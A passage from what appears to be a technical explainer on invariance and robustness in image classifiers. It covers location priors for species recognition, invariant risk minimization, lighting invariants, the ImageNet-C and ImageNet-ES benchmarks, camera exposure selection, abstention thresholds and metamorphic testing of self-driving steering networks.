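Adding place and date improved accuracy by more than 12 points on the 2018 collection, with almost all of the gain coming from place. Location still helped a stronger classifier that used larger pictures, raising its accuracy by 11 points (66.2% to 77.5%). It barely helped with everyday categories such as "band" or "iPod", because these are found nearly everywhere.

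Later work also finds that location information helps classifiers identify species. *TorchSpatial* (2024) compares many ways of representing location on five collections of species and finds that most of them help. *RANGE* (2025) reports higher accuracy with every location model it tested, and *iNatAg* (2025) reports consistent gains for crops and weeds.

How strongly location should count is a separate question. *Generating Binary Species Range Maps* (2024) tested maps that mark each species as present or absent, so that a classifier can never name a species outside its marked range. Most of these maps improved on the 75.4% accuracy of pictures alone. Maps that marked a species as present only where its estimated probability was at least 0.5 did not help, but a cut-off of 0.1, which rules out fewer species, did. Any such map also prevents the classifier from identifying an escaped zoo animal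 or a newly arrived invasive species, however clear the picture.

Mac Aodha and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers report animals from some regions much more than from others. They suggest this may not matter much, because the test pictures probably have the same bias. This assumption is reasonable for an app whose future users will resemble its past ones, but it fails when biologists move to new cameras.

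### Cow or camel?

A small calculation shows how the same evidence can help in one place and mislead in another. Suppose the picture contains either a cow or a camel, on either grass or sand. The pixels of the animal itself favour cow over camel by 10 to 1, meaning that they are ten times as likely if the animal is a cow. Cows make up 95% of the animals on grass and 5% of those on sand. If the animal's appearance and the background are independent given the species, one can multiply the odds:

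odds of cow = (odds of cow on this surface) × (odds from the animal's pixels).

On grass, the odds that the animal is a cow are 95/5 × 10 = 190, a probability of about 0.995. On sand, they are 5/95 × 10 = 0.53, a probability of about 0.34, so the best answer is "camel" even though the animal looks like a cow. If both species are equally common on both surfaces, the odds are 1 × 10 and the probability is about 0.91 on either surface.

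None of these three results is a mistake. "Camel" is a well-reasoned answer where 95% of the animals on sand are camels. It becomes an error if the classifier keeps using that figure where it isn't true.

We need one more assumption to work out how much accuracy a classifier loses by ignoring the background. Suppose the animal's pixels always favor one species by 10 to 1, and that this species is the right one in 10 cases out of 11, as those odds imply. A classifier that has learned the 95% figure will then always choose the species that the surface suggests, because odds of 19 to 1 outweigh odds of 10 to 1. Another classifier ignores the surface and chooses the species that the animal's pixels favor.

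| Share of animals on their usual surface | Follows the surface | Follows the animal |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, as in training | 95% | 91% |
| 50%, no link between species and surface | 50% | 91% |
| 5%, link reversed | 5% | 91% |

Requiring invariance to the background lowers accuracy by four points as long as the link holds, and raises it by 41 if the link disappears. The two classifiers do equally well when about 91% of the animals are on their usual surface. Someone sure that the share will stay above this should want the classifier to use the background. Real classifiers get evidence of varying strength and can combine both sources, so the choice is rarely this stark, but the direction of the trade-off is the same.

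If the new shares are known, replacing 95% with the correct figure and keeping the rest of the calculation is better than ignoring the surface. This is easy when location is handled separately, as in the system of Mac Aodha and colleagues, but much harder when a single network has learned grass and cow together from the same pixels.

The independence assumption can also fail. Tall grass hides a cow's legs, and light reflected from sand changes the colour of its coat, so the animal's pixels depend partly on the surface. Mac Aodha and colleagues make the same assumption about a picture and its location, but note that the background can contain information about location. If their picture classifier has already used the savanna behind an antelope, multiplying its output by a probability based on location counts some of the same evidence twice.

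### The same picture with another background

Counterfactual invariance also has a formal definition, which makes it possible to work out what it implies for ordinary data. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) starts from tests in which someone alters an input and looks at what happens to the prediction. Let X(z) be the picture as it would have been with background z. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to the background if

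f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for any two backgrounds z and z′.

Pasting a cow onto a beach is an attempt to produce such a pair. Ordinary image collections don't contain any, because nobody can photograph the same cow in two places at the same moment. The paper therefore derives consequences of the condition that can be measured in ordinary data, and trains models to satisfy them. It warns that a method suited to one causal structure may not work for another.

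Whether the label causes the picture or the picture causes the label determines which statistical pattern an invariant classifier produces. In wildlife photographs the label causes the picture, since being a cow makes the animal look like one. The classifier that relies on the animal returns "cow" for 91% of cows on grass and 91% of cows on sand, so the test should check whether predictions are independent of the background *within each species*. Over all animals, the same classifier returns "cow" for 87% of pictures on grass and 13% on sand, because cows make up a larger share of the animals on grass. Requiring these two figures to be equal would penalize the classifier for correct predictions.

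Now suppose the picture causes the label. Two inspectors grade apples from photographs. The strict one photographs her apples on a dark tray and the lenient one uses a white tray. Both get the same mix of apples. The dark tray then predicts low grades, although it has nothing to do with quality. A classifier that looks only at the apple will give the same spread of grades on both trays, so predictions should be independent of the background across all the apples. Among apples graded "good", however, those on the dark tray are better on average because the strict inspector demands more, so the classifier's predictions within that grade will rightly differ between the trays.

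Checking one pattern where the other applies can reject a good classifier. Even the correct pattern does not prove invariance, because a classifier that responds to the background in opposite ways for different cows could produce the same overall rates on grass and sand. In both examples, someone also has to decide that the background or the tray is the factor z, since the condition could equally be written with the animal as z and the background as the thing to recognise. They must then record the value of z for every picture.

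### Predictors that stay stable

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) does not ask for the name of the factor. It asks for training data from several environments, such as different farms, hospitals or cameras, and keeps only what predicts the label in the same way in all of them. The program first turns a picture x into a set of features φ(x), and then a classifier w turns the features into a label. With R_e for the average loss in environment e, the task is to

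minimise the sum of R_e(w ∘ φ) over all training environments e, such that w is the best possible classifier on φ in each environment separately.

In the cow example, suppose 95% of the animals are on their usual surface in one region and 80% in another. Each region has as many cows as camels, and as many pictures on grass as on sand. A cow-like animal on sand then has a 0.34 probability of being a cow in the first region and 0.71 in the second, so no single classifier that uses the surface is best in both. From the animal's pixels alone, the probability is 0.91 in both regions, so the method should use the animal and ignore the surface.

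The result depends on the two regions, though. If the share were 95% in both, the surface would pass the test and be kept. It would probably also pass if someone divided the pictures by day of the week.

Even the animal's own appearance can fail an invariance test. If cows made up only a fifth of all animals in the second region, the probability of a cow given the same cow-like pixels would be 0.71 there and 0.91 in the first region, and the method would treat the animal's appearance as unstable. Bühlmann rules this out in his related statistical framework by requiring that an environment neither act directly on the label nor change the mechanism that links the inputs to the label. Camera traps break the first condition because every location has its own mix of species.

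Lopez-Paz repeats the method's original worked example, in which this problem does not arise. An input X₁ causes the target Y, which causes a second input X₂, and the environment sets the noise level e in X₁ and Y. The best coefficient for predicting Y from X₁ alone is always 1, but for X₂ alone it is e²/(e² + ½), which is 0.67 when e is 1 and 0.89 when e is 2. Ordinary training would use both inputs because that lowers the training error. The stable input, X₁, is a cause of the target, whereas every pixel in a photograph of an animal is an effect of the species or of something else. This is why the cow example needed the extra assumption about equal numbers.

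The mathematical guarantees are also narrow. According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the main result, that stability in training carries over to all other environments, holds only for linear models and sufficiently diverse training environments. The optimisation problem is so hard that researchers use approximations. Lopez-Paz, one of the four people who proposed the method, now writes that there was limited evidence that it outperformed ordinary training.

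### Finding the environments

Even in the newest work, someone still has to choose the environments. Lopez-Paz quotes the philosopher Federica Russo, who finds no "golden recipe" for selecting them in social science, and he considers this a central obstacle in machine learning too. He writes that human operators mostly make the choice today, through the data they collect, edit or generate. One exception he mentions is an algorithm that tries to discover environments from the data.

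His own proposal is to ask a language model which perspectives might change the answer to a question, have it answer from each, and keep what the answers share. He hopes that written reasoning will reveal shortcuts that a label alone would not, such as "I can see water in the background, so it is a waterbird". He acknowledges that this only works if the stated reasoning is the model's actual reasoning. The proposal is a sketch without experiments. Because all the answers come from one model, the method also can't expose errors that are present throughout that model's training data.

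In *Active Learning of Robust Models*, Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026) use records that often already exist to look for environments. In active learning, a program chooses which unlabelled pictures a person should label next, usually those it is least certain about. This fails on Waterbirds because a classifier that has learned to associate land with land birds will confidently mislabel a duck in a forest, so that picture may never be chosen for labelling.

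The researchers instead average the uncertainty over each source of pictures, such as a country or a camera, and request labels from the most uncertain sources. In their example, Portugal and Spain may have nearly the same birds in the same settings, so drawing equally from Portugal, Spain and Iceland would waste labels. In a test with coloured handwritten digits, where colour was the misleading feature, their best method needed about 67 labels to reach a worst-group accuracy of 60%, while drawing equally from every source needed about 257.

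In the main experiments on Waterbirds and the digits, the researchers put all the exceptions into one of four sources, an arrangement that suits the method well. The method's advantage shrank when they made the sources more mixed, as real ones would be. They also tested it on tissue images from five hospitals, but nobody had labelled the relevant groups, so they could report accuracy only for the hospital where the classifier did worst. That figure would not reveal a group of patients that the classifier handles badly in all five.

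## Changing the light: digital brightness and real lamps

Pasting a cow onto a beach changes the background but can leave the cow's own pixels unchanged, whereas dimming the light changes every pixel, including the ones that show what the animal is. The animal is still a cow, but in a dark enough photograph nobody could tell that it is there.

Light also mixes with the colour of the surface it falls on. The standard model of a matte surface, which scatters light evenly in all directions, is

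pixel brightness = paint × lamp × angle,

where paint is the share of light that the surface reflects, lamp is the strength of the light, and angle is a number between 0 and 1 that is largest when the surface faces the lamp. The camera records only the product. A grey wall in strong light and a white wall in weak light can therefore produce the same pixel, and so can a white wall under an orange lamp and an orange wall under a white one.

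### Why no useful feature ignores all lighting

*In search of illumination invariants* (Chen, Belhumeur and Jacobs, 2000) showed that, for matte objects, no function of an image can be both invariant to lighting and able to tell objects apart. A classifier for such objects therefore cannot rely on a feature that lighting never affects.

A simple construction shows why. Take any two pictures of the same size, such as one of a cow and one of a camel. It is possible to design a single matte relief that looks like the cow when a lamp shines from the right and like the camel when a lamp shines from the left. Let I and J be the brightness of the same pixel in the two pictures. At that point, give the relief a left-to-right slope of

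slope = (J − I) / (J + I).

With both lamps at 45 degrees, the surface catches light from the right in proportion to 1 − slope and from the left in proportion to 1 + slope. If I is 60 and J is 20, the slope is −0.5 and the two amounts are 1.5 and 0.5. Paint with a strength of 40 then gives 60 under the right lamp and 20 under the left. A steeper surface catches less light overall, but this affects both pictures equally, so stronger paint can make up for it. The slope always lies between −1 and 1, so neither lamp leaves any part of the relief in shadow.

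A feature that doesn't change with lighting must have the same value for this relief under both lamps, and therefore for the picture of the cow and the picture of the camel. The construction works for any two pictures, so the feature has the same value for all of them and can't be used to tell a cow from a camel.

The impossibility covers every conceivable matte object, including reliefs that nobody would make, and every position of the lamp. Useful invariants can exist if we allow fewer changes, which means a smaller set S in the notation of the first section. If the lamp only becomes stronger, it multiplies every pixel by the same number, so the ratio between two neighbouring pixels stays the same. *Color Subspaces as Photometric Invariants*, by Zickler, Mallick and colleagues, describes functions of a colour image that are unaffected by the mirror-like highlights on shiny surfaces.

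The other way is to accept a feature that the light usually changes very little. Chen and colleagues chose the direction of the image gradient, an arrow at each pixel that points in the direction in which brightness rises fastest. At the border of a black patch on a white cow, the arrow points from black to white in both strong and weak light. They collected more than 20 million gradients from 1,280 images of 20 inanimate objects under varying light, and confirmed that the direction is insensitive to where the light comes from. They used the distribution of these gradients to build a measure of how alike two images are, and tested it on face recognition. Such a measure can indicate that two pictures are unlikely to show the same object, but it can't rule out that they do.

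Similarly, a neural network trained on photographs can learn how real objects tend to look in the kinds of light its training pictures contain, and this may work well. But it isn't guaranteed to work in other light, so someone has to test it.

### Brightness as arithmetic: ImageNet-C

The easiest test changes the pixel values in a finished photograph. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) did this to ImageNet's validation photographs to create ImageNet-C, the collection of corrupted images that appeared among the shape and texture experiments. They applied 15 types of corruption, including brightness, contrast and fog, from four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital changes). Each type comes in five severities, which makes 75 versions. They chose corruptions that they considered common in real images, and argued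 that classifiers should be stable under them because snow, blur or a new photo filter rarely confuses people.

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so they divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

corruption error = (sum of the network's error rates over the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates over the same five),

written as a percentage. A second version, relative corruption error, first subtracts each network's error rate on the original photographs, so it compares how much the two networks lose. The error rates of ResNet-50 under corruption in this table follow from the published scores.

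| | Original photographs | Brightness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, error rate | 43.5% | 56.5% | 85.3% |
| ResNet-50, error rate | 23.9% | about 32% | about 61% |
| ResNet-50, corruption error | | 57% | 71% |
| ResNet-50, relative corruption error | | 62% | 89% |

Averaged over all 15 types, ResNet-50 had a corruption error of 76.7% and a relative corruption error of 105.0%. It made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but corruption added slightly more mistakes for ResNet-50 than for AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness had barely changed between the two designs. ResNet-50 improved most on brightness.

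Because AlexNet made fewer errors under brightness than under contrast, one percentage point of error under brightness adds about one and a half times as much to the average as one under contrast (85.3 / 56.5). The scores for the 15 types count equally, although the researchers define corruption robustness as an average that reflects how often each corruption occurs in the world. A user whose camera is often used in dim light and never in frost should calculate a different average.

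A companion collection, ImageNet-P, changes the picture in tiny steps and counts how often the label changes from one frame to the next. For brightness, this happened in 4.9% of steps for AlexNet and about 3.0% for ResNet-50. A brightness sequence has 30 steps, so ResNet-50 changed its label about 0.9 times per sequence on average, although each step was very small. (What the paper calls "flip rate" is this share divided by AlexNet's, unlike the flip rate defined in the first section.)

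### What the arithmetic leaves out

A uniform brightness shift adds the same amount to every pixel or multiplies every pixel by the same number. Real lamps change pixels unevenly. A lamp on the left darkens the right side of the cow and can throw a shadow across its flank, which creates an edge where the animal has none. A reddish lamp raises the red values more than the blue ones, so all the colours change, by different amounts for different surfaces.

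Photographs taken in a dark room are also noisier. Light arrives as photons, and the number that reaches a pixel varies randomly by about the square root of its average. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons is therefore off by about 100, or 1%, while one that collects 100 photons is off by about 10, or 10%. If the camera amplifies the weak signal to brighten the picture, it amplifies the noise too. Darkening a well-lit photograph by a factor of 100 on a computer leaves the noise at about 1%, apart from rounding, so the result is much less noisy than a photograph taken in dim light.

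ImageNet-C includes several kinds of noise, and Hendrycks and Dietterich mention that one of them can appear in low light. But each image receives only one type of corruption. A photo taken in a dark room may be both dim and noisy, and also blurred because the camera has to keep its shutter open for longer.

### Photographing a screen: ImageNet-ES

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) used a real camera and real lamps for the test in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. They built a small dark room with a large screen, two ceiling lamps and a computer-controlled camera. They showed 2,000 ImageNet photographs, ten for each of 200 classes, on the screen and photographed each one with the lamps on and off, using many camera settings. Three people then checked that the new pictures lined up with the originals.

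Three settings determine how bright a photograph becomes. Shutter speed is how long the sensor collects light, and a slow shutter blurs anything that moves. Aperture is the size of the opening that lets the light in, and a wide one keeps less of the scene in focus. ISO is the sensor's sensitivity, and a high value brings more noise. For half of the source pictures the researchers used four values of each setting, or 64 combinations, and for the other half, the test set, they used three values, or 27 combinations. They also took five photographs with automatic exposure, where the camera chooses. The total is

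1,000 × 2 × (64 + 5) + 1,000 × 2 × (27 + 5) = 202,000 photographs.

Across the 27 test combinations, shutter speed varies by a factor of 250, ISO by a factor of 64, and the light admitted by the aperture by a factor of about 10, so the brightest and darkest combinations differ in exposure by a factor of roughly 160,000. The researchers acknowledge that some photographs lost their essential features, so an average over all combinations includes failures that no classifier could avoid.

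The table shows test-set accuracy for a few of the models. EfficientNet-B0 is a small network meant for lightweight devices, OpenCLIP-h is a large version of CLIP, and DINOv2-g has over a billion parameters and was trained on a curated collection of images.

| | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | Average of 27 combinations | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
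| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

Switching the lamps on or off affected accuracy far less than changing the camera settings did. With automatic exposure, the lamps changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points, depending on the model. Under any fixed combination of camera settings, they changed it by at most 18.2 points. With the lamps on, ResNet-50 scored 79.0% with the best settings and 4.5% with the worst.

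Part of the explanation is that the screen glows, so it remains visible in a dark room. The glow may also explain why automatic exposure did worse than the average combination for most models, since a bright screen in a dark room could mislead the camera's light meter. Baek and colleagues instead emphasise that manufacturers design automatic exposure to please people, not classifiers. Some of the photographs that worked best for the models looked too pale for a person to make out easily.

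The researchers also asked whether training on digitally altered images prepares a network for real changes. They trained a ResNet-50 further on ordinary photographs with simple crops and flips, then tried adding two strong digital distortion methods, DeepAugment and AugMix.

| Further training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Digital distortions added | 57.4% | 49.1% |
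| Half of the pictures from the ES camera | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| ES camera and digital distortions | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Each kind of training helped almost only on its own kind of test. This agrees with what Taori and colleagues found when they compared corrupted photographs with new ones. But the separation may not be so clean in general. Another ResNet-50, trained throughout with the same two distortion methods, scored 11 points higher on ImageNet-ES than the ordinary version. It was also trained on many more images, so it's unclear whether the distortions or the extra images helped.

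### Prints under six kinds of light

A year later, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, replaced the glowing screen with prints. They printed each of the 1,000 test pictures on a paper-like A4 plastic sheet, chosen to reflect little glare, and fixed it 28 centimetres from the camera. They took the same 32 shots of each print under six lighting conditions, which differed in the strength and direction of the two lamps. The resulting 192,000 photographs form a collection called ImageNet-ES-Diverse.

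They excluded the lamps-off condition from the test's domain because it produced black pictures with no information in them. Turning the lamps off was a mild change in the earlier collection, but here it would have left nothing in the picture to label.

The next table shows accuracy averaged over 12 models, which scored 90.7% on the original pictures.

| How the camera's settings are chosen | Screen, two lighting conditions | Prints, six lighting conditions |
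|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| At random from the 27 combinations | 65.6% | 21.4% |
| The one combination that is best overall | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| By the model's confidence, for each picture | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| With knowledge of the correct answer, for each picture | 95.4% | 77.3% |

Models did much worse on prints than on the screen, but light may not be the only reason, because printing also changes colours and detail. The table has no row for prints photographed under ideal conditions. Even if a print counts as a success when any one of its 27 photographs gets the right label, accuracy reaches only 77.3%. This measure is the reverse of Xiao and colleagues' search for one background that fools the classifier.

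Neither collection tests the kind of change that makes lighting invariants impossible. A flat sheet faces the lamp at nearly the same angle everywhere, so moving the lamp can't darken one side of a printed cow or reveal the curve of its back. The shading on the cow comes from the sun in the original photograph. Baek and colleagues had already noted this limitation of photographing displays, and suggested real objects or prints as more realistic. Prints remove the screen's glow but are still flat, so testing how lighting interacts with shape would require real objects.

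### Letting the classifier choose the exposure

The fourth row of the table is a method called Lens. The camera photographs the scene under several settings, the model classifies every photograph, and the system keeps the one with the highest confidence. If P(c | x) is the probability that the model assigns to class c for photograph x, its confidence is

confidence(x) = the largest P(c | x) over all classes c.

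The method needs no correct labels and doesn't change the model. In terms of target, modifier, domain and tolerance, it narrows the domain. The designers use the camera to keep bad exposures from reaching the classifier, rather than requiring the classifier to handle them.

Lens raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 32.1% to 78.6% on the screen and from 17.6% to 43.3% on the prints.

Baek and colleagues argue that the best settings depend on the model and the scene, so no fixed choice will work. The screen results support this, since Lens beat the best fixed combination by 12 points. For prints the advantage was only 1.5 points, and three of the 12 models did slightly better with the fixed combination. The comparison is a little unfair to Lens, because the researchers used the correct answers to find the fixed combination. Still, an engineer with one camera in one well-understood place might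 get most of the benefit by measuring which exposure works and keeping it.

Lens also needs time to take its photographs, 2.41 seconds for all 27. A version limited to the 18 fastest exposures took 0.16 seconds, and with ResNet-18, a smaller network, its accuracy on the screen was almost the same (73.7% instead of 73.8%). On prints, accuracy fell from 34.6% to 25.1%, presumably because prints don't glow and a short exposure collects too little light from them.

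Confidence is also an imperfect guide, because a model can be confident and wrong. The researchers attribute much of the gap between Lens and the last row of the table to this overconfidence.

### Vision-language models

Im, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Plasticity*, tried to make camera control less dependent on confidence, using CLIP. For each scene, their method works as follows:

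1. The camera takes 27 photographs, and the program makes 63 cropped or mirrored copies of each.
2. It compares the early stages of CLIP's processing of these photographs with typical values for ordinary ImageNet pictures, and keeps the five camera settings that come closest.
3. From the 320 remaining versions of the scene, it keeps the 3% with the most certain predictions, and these vote on the label.

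They report accuracy separately for each lighting condition. In the table, L1 is the same lamps-on condition as in the first collection, and all columns use the same tuned version of CLIP, which scored 89.0% on the original pictures.

| | Automatic exposure | Most confident photograph (Lens) | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, lamps on | 55.0% | 85.1% | 87.5% |
| Screen, lamps off | 50.2% | 83.7% | 88.2% |
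| Prints, L1 | 40.6% | 65.9% | 69.3% |
| Prints, L2 | 39.8% | 64.8% | 67.5% |
| Prints, L3 | 41.2% | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| Prints, L4 | 40.2% | 64.9% | 66.7% |
| Prints, L6 | 38.5% | 63.6% | 66.0% |
| Prints, L7 | 36.5% | 62.7% | 65.0% |

Reading down a column shows the effect of the lamps, and reading across a row shows the effect of the camera. For prints under automatic exposure, the best and worst lighting conditions differ by less than 5 points. Within any single condition, choosing the exposure well adds more than 20. So a report that CLIP "loses 50 points when the light changes" would blame the wrong thing. Most of the loss appears in all six conditions, and it comes from the printing, the camera and its settings. (These collections contain the matched pictures needed for a flip rate, but the three papers report accuracy.)

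Im and colleagues also tested whether digital processing after a photograph is taken could replace adjustments made in the camera. They tested seven existing methods that adapt CLIP to each new picture, adding digital changes in hue, saturation and brightness to the automatically exposed photographs. These changes made all seven methods 0.3 to 8.1 points worse on the screen pictures and made almost no difference on prints. Their explanation is that later processing cannot recover light the sensor never measured.

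The second step of their own method, selection, adds little accuracy. The full method scores 67.3% on prints, compared with 66.4% when the program skips selection and considers all 27 photographs for the vote. Five settings chosen at random give 61.9%. Most of the benefit seems to come from having many different exposures and discarding the uncertain predictions. The selection is also sensitive to which stages of CLIP's processing it compares. Using all 12 instead of the first three lowers the accuracy on prints to 18.2%.

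The method suits scenes that stay still, and the researchers suggest using it for fixed security cameras, automated inspection and computer-assisted surgery. They tested only versions of CLIP, which is much older than the chat-style models people use in 2026, so these figures don't show how much worse the newest models do in bad light.

### Declining to answer

People can retake a photograph only if something signals that the first one was inadequate. The program for diabetic eye disease in Thailand, described in the first section, gave such a signal. In that 2020 field study by Beede and colleagues, it gave no grade for many photographs taken in poor light.

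The formula f(T(x)) = f(x) does not naturally account for a program that declines to grade a picture. Suppose a tester photographs 100 eyes in good light and then in dim light, and the program grades all the bright pictures. Of the dim ones, it declines 30, gives 63 the same grade as before and gives 7 a different one. If declining counts as a changed answer, the flip rate is 37%. If the tester leaves out the declined pictures, it is 7 out of 70, or 10%. But under the second method, a program that declines every dim picture except one, and gives that one the same grade as before, has a flip rate of zero. The tester therefore has to report both the share of pictures that received an answer and the flip rate among those.

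Whether a program should decline depends on what its mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that its best answer is right, w the cost of a wrong answer and d the cost of declining, such as the time needed to take another picture or to send the patient to a specialist. Answering costs (1 − p) × w on average, so declining is better when

p < 1 − d / w.

If a wrong grade is 20 times as bad as a repeated photograph, the program should decline whenever it is less than 95% sure. If a wrong answer is only twice as bad, as it might be for an app that sorts holiday pictures, the program should answer whenever it is at least 50% sure. Both programs could contain the same classifier, because the threshold, like the choice of S, depends on what the program is used for and not on the images.

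The rule assumes that the program's estimate of p is accurate, but in bad light it may not be. In a 2024 paper, Baek and colleagues compared five scores that a system can use to decide which pictures to reject. They tested whether each score accepted the pictures that the classifier got right and rejected the ones it got wrong. The oldest and simplest score, the classifier's confidence, followed accuracy fairly well across the different exposures. ViM, a newer score, was the best at recognising pictures of things outside the classifier's list of labels, but under the worst exposures it accepted many pictures that the classifier got wrong.

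Even a simple confidence check misses some errors. Im and colleagues found that, among the photographs of prints that Lens selected because the classifier was most confident about them, many of the wrong answers came from pictures that CLIP processed very differently from ordinary ones. A clinic could separately check how unusual each picture is and ask for a new photograph if it is too unusual, however confident the classifier is.

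Requiring a program to decline is better than requiring the same answer when the picture no longer contains the evidence. If a dim photograph doesn't show the damaged blood vessels, the correct grade for the patient hasn't changed, but a program that gives that grade is guessing, and a test that demands the same answer rewards the guess. Requiring it to decline is worse when the evidence is still there. If a specialist can easily grade the dim photograph, a program that declines it has a weakness, and a score that treats declining as correct hides that weakness. Telling the two cases apart requires an independent way to judge what the picture still shows. People's judgement is not always enough, because the models in the camera experiments did well on some exposures that people found hard to read.

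Someone must also be able to act on the refusal. A nurse can repeat a photograph or refer the patient, but a car on a dark stretch of road must respond within a fraction of a second, even if only by slowing down. Refusals also aren't spread evenly. If one clinic has a badly lit room and another a well-lit one, an overall rate of 15% could mean 30% in the first and none in the second, and the first clinic's patients would have to make the extra journeys and repeat visits. A better lamp would probably help them more than a more tolerant classifier.

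## Road cameras: writing an invariance as a software test

A self-driving car has to steer using whatever images its camera captures, so its developers need to know before it drives how rain, fog and glare affect its steering. Collecting real test data is expensive because someone has to drive the same roads in every kind of weather and record what a good driver does. Editing rain into an existing picture is easier, but nobody has recorded the correct steering angle for the edited picture.

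Software testers call a source of correct outputs a test oracle, and they often have to work without one. Someone testing a program that computes sines may not know the sine of 1.3, but does know that sin(−1.3) must equal −sin(1.3). If the program's two outputs break this rule, at least one of them is wrong. Rules of this kind are metamorphic relations. *DeepRoad* (2018), a paper on testing driving software, uses the sine function as its example and gives a general form. In the notation of the first section, it reads

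f(T(x)) = U(f(x)) for every input x,

where T is a change to the input and U is the matching change to the output. For the sine, both reverse the sign. If U leaves the output alone, the relation is the invariance condition from the first section.

Other choices of U can express equivariance. For example, mirroring the picture should reverse the sign of the steering angle, at least on an empty road without signs or markings. If f returns a speed and T adds fog, the relation could be an inequality, since the car should not go faster in fog than in clear air.

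The rule for sines follows from mathematics, but a rule about driving in rain has no comparable basis. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes the weather changes in one such test as "assumed" to leave the correct output unchanged.

### Steering through artificial fog

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, tested three neural networks that had come second, third and sixth in a competition run by Udacity, an online education company. Each network turned camera pictures into a steering angle. The researchers cited real accidents as motivation, including a fatal one in which a Tesla's camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky.

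The researchers used nine kinds of change: brightness, contrast, blur, shifting, scaling, shearing, rotation, fog and rain. For brightness they added between 10 and 100 to every pixel, and for contrast they multiplied every pixel by 1.2 to 3. All of these brightness and contrast settings make the picture lighter, so they don't test driving at dusk. The researchers made the fog and rain with Photoshop filters.

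Tian and colleagues use the relation that the steering angle should not change significantly with lighting, weather, blur or small geometric changes. This is plausible because the networks control only the steering. A careful driver follows the same curve in fog but takes it more slowly, so fog is irrelevant to the angle but not to the speed. They acknowledge that a complete system must also brake and accelerate, and expect their method to carry over to those outputs. It might, but the relation for fog would have to change to allow for the lower speed.

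### Why steering needs a tolerance

A small edit usually changes a classifier's scores slightly without changing which label scores highest. But almost any edit will change a steering angle in some decimal place, so a test that required equal angles would fail nearly every time. There is also usually no single correct angle, because a car can take a curve safely in slightly different ways.

Tian and colleagues therefore accept an angle if

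(s − f(T(x)))² ≤ λ × E,

where s is the angle that a human driver steered at the original picture, f(T(x)) is the network's angle for the changed picture, E is the network's mean squared error on the original pictures, and λ is a multiplier that the tester chooses. If E is 0.01 and λ is 5, the squared deviation may reach 0.05, so the angle may differ from the driver's by √0.05, or about 0.22. The competition's data express angles as fractions of 25 degrees, which makes this about 5.6 degrees.

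Whether a 5.6-degree error is acceptable depends on the road and the speed. The angle in the paper is that of the front wheels. In a car with 2.7 metres between its axles, travelling at 30 km/h, a 5.6-degree error moves the car about 1.3 metres sideways in one second, enough to leave an ordinary lane. The network receives new images continually and may correct the error, but a tester could use this kind of calculation to derive a tolerance from what the car has to do.

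Tian and colleagues derived theirs from each network's errors, which were larger than those in this example. The table uses a multiplier of 5 and assumes the published errors are in the competition's units.

| | Mean squared error | Accepted deviation | Reported failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rambo | 0.05 | 0.50 (12.5 degrees) | 4,854 |
| Chauffeur | 0.06 | 0.55 (13.7 degrees) | 1,092 |
| Epoch | 0.10 | 0.71 (17.7 degrees) | 393 |

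The car's wheels turn by at most 25 degrees, so each network could be wrong by at least half of that without a reported failure. The least accurate network also had the widest tolerance and the fewest failures. The failure counts are therefore not a fair ranking of the three networks, though they don't show how much the tolerance contributed.

The rule also compares the network's angle for the changed picture with the driver's angle, rather than with the network's own angle for the original picture. The test therefore needs a recorded driver's angle only for the original. With the tolerance of 0.22, a network can pass even if its answer changes by 0.4, from 0.2 left of the driver's angle to 0.2 right of it. A network can also fail without changing its answer, if that answer was already outside the tolerance.

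### What a larger multiplier hides

The next table gives the number of reported failures for all three networks together. The simple changes are all those except fog and rain, and the last kind of test combines several changes in one picture. (One sentence in the paper gives the fog and rain counts the other way round, but its tables agree on these.)

| Multiplier | Simple changes | Fog | Rain | Combinations | Total |
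|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 | 39,690 |
| 3 | 2,414 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 | 10,279 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 | 6,339 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 | 3,464 |

The researchers reviewed the 6,339 failures reported at a multiplier of 5 and agreed that 130 were false alarms, in which the steering was safe, leaving 6,209 that they considered real. A multiplier of 10 produces only 3,464 reports, so at least 2,745 of the real failures go unreported even though the networks are the same. With a multiplier of 1, many unaltered pictures would fail too, because the test would allow no more than the network's average squared error.

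Of the 6,339 failures, 4,112 (65%) were Rambo's in fog. Unlike the other two networks, Rambo works on the differences between consecutive pictures. Adding fog to each picture separately might disturb those differences more than real fog would, so this result may be a poor guide to how Rambo performs in real fog.

Some of the simple changes, such as rotating a picture by 30 degrees, may call for different steering. The researchers therefore counted a simple change, at a given strength, only if the network's mean squared error on the changed pictures stayed within 0.03 of its error on the originals. This means that which changes count as irrelevant depends on the network's own behaviour. If extra brightness made a network steer badly almost everywhere, its error would rise, so the filter would drop that brightness setting and the count would include none of those failures. Widening the limit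 from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the number of failures counted at a multiplier of 5 from 95 to 641. The researchers did not filter fog and rain, because they had decided that the output should stay the same in both.

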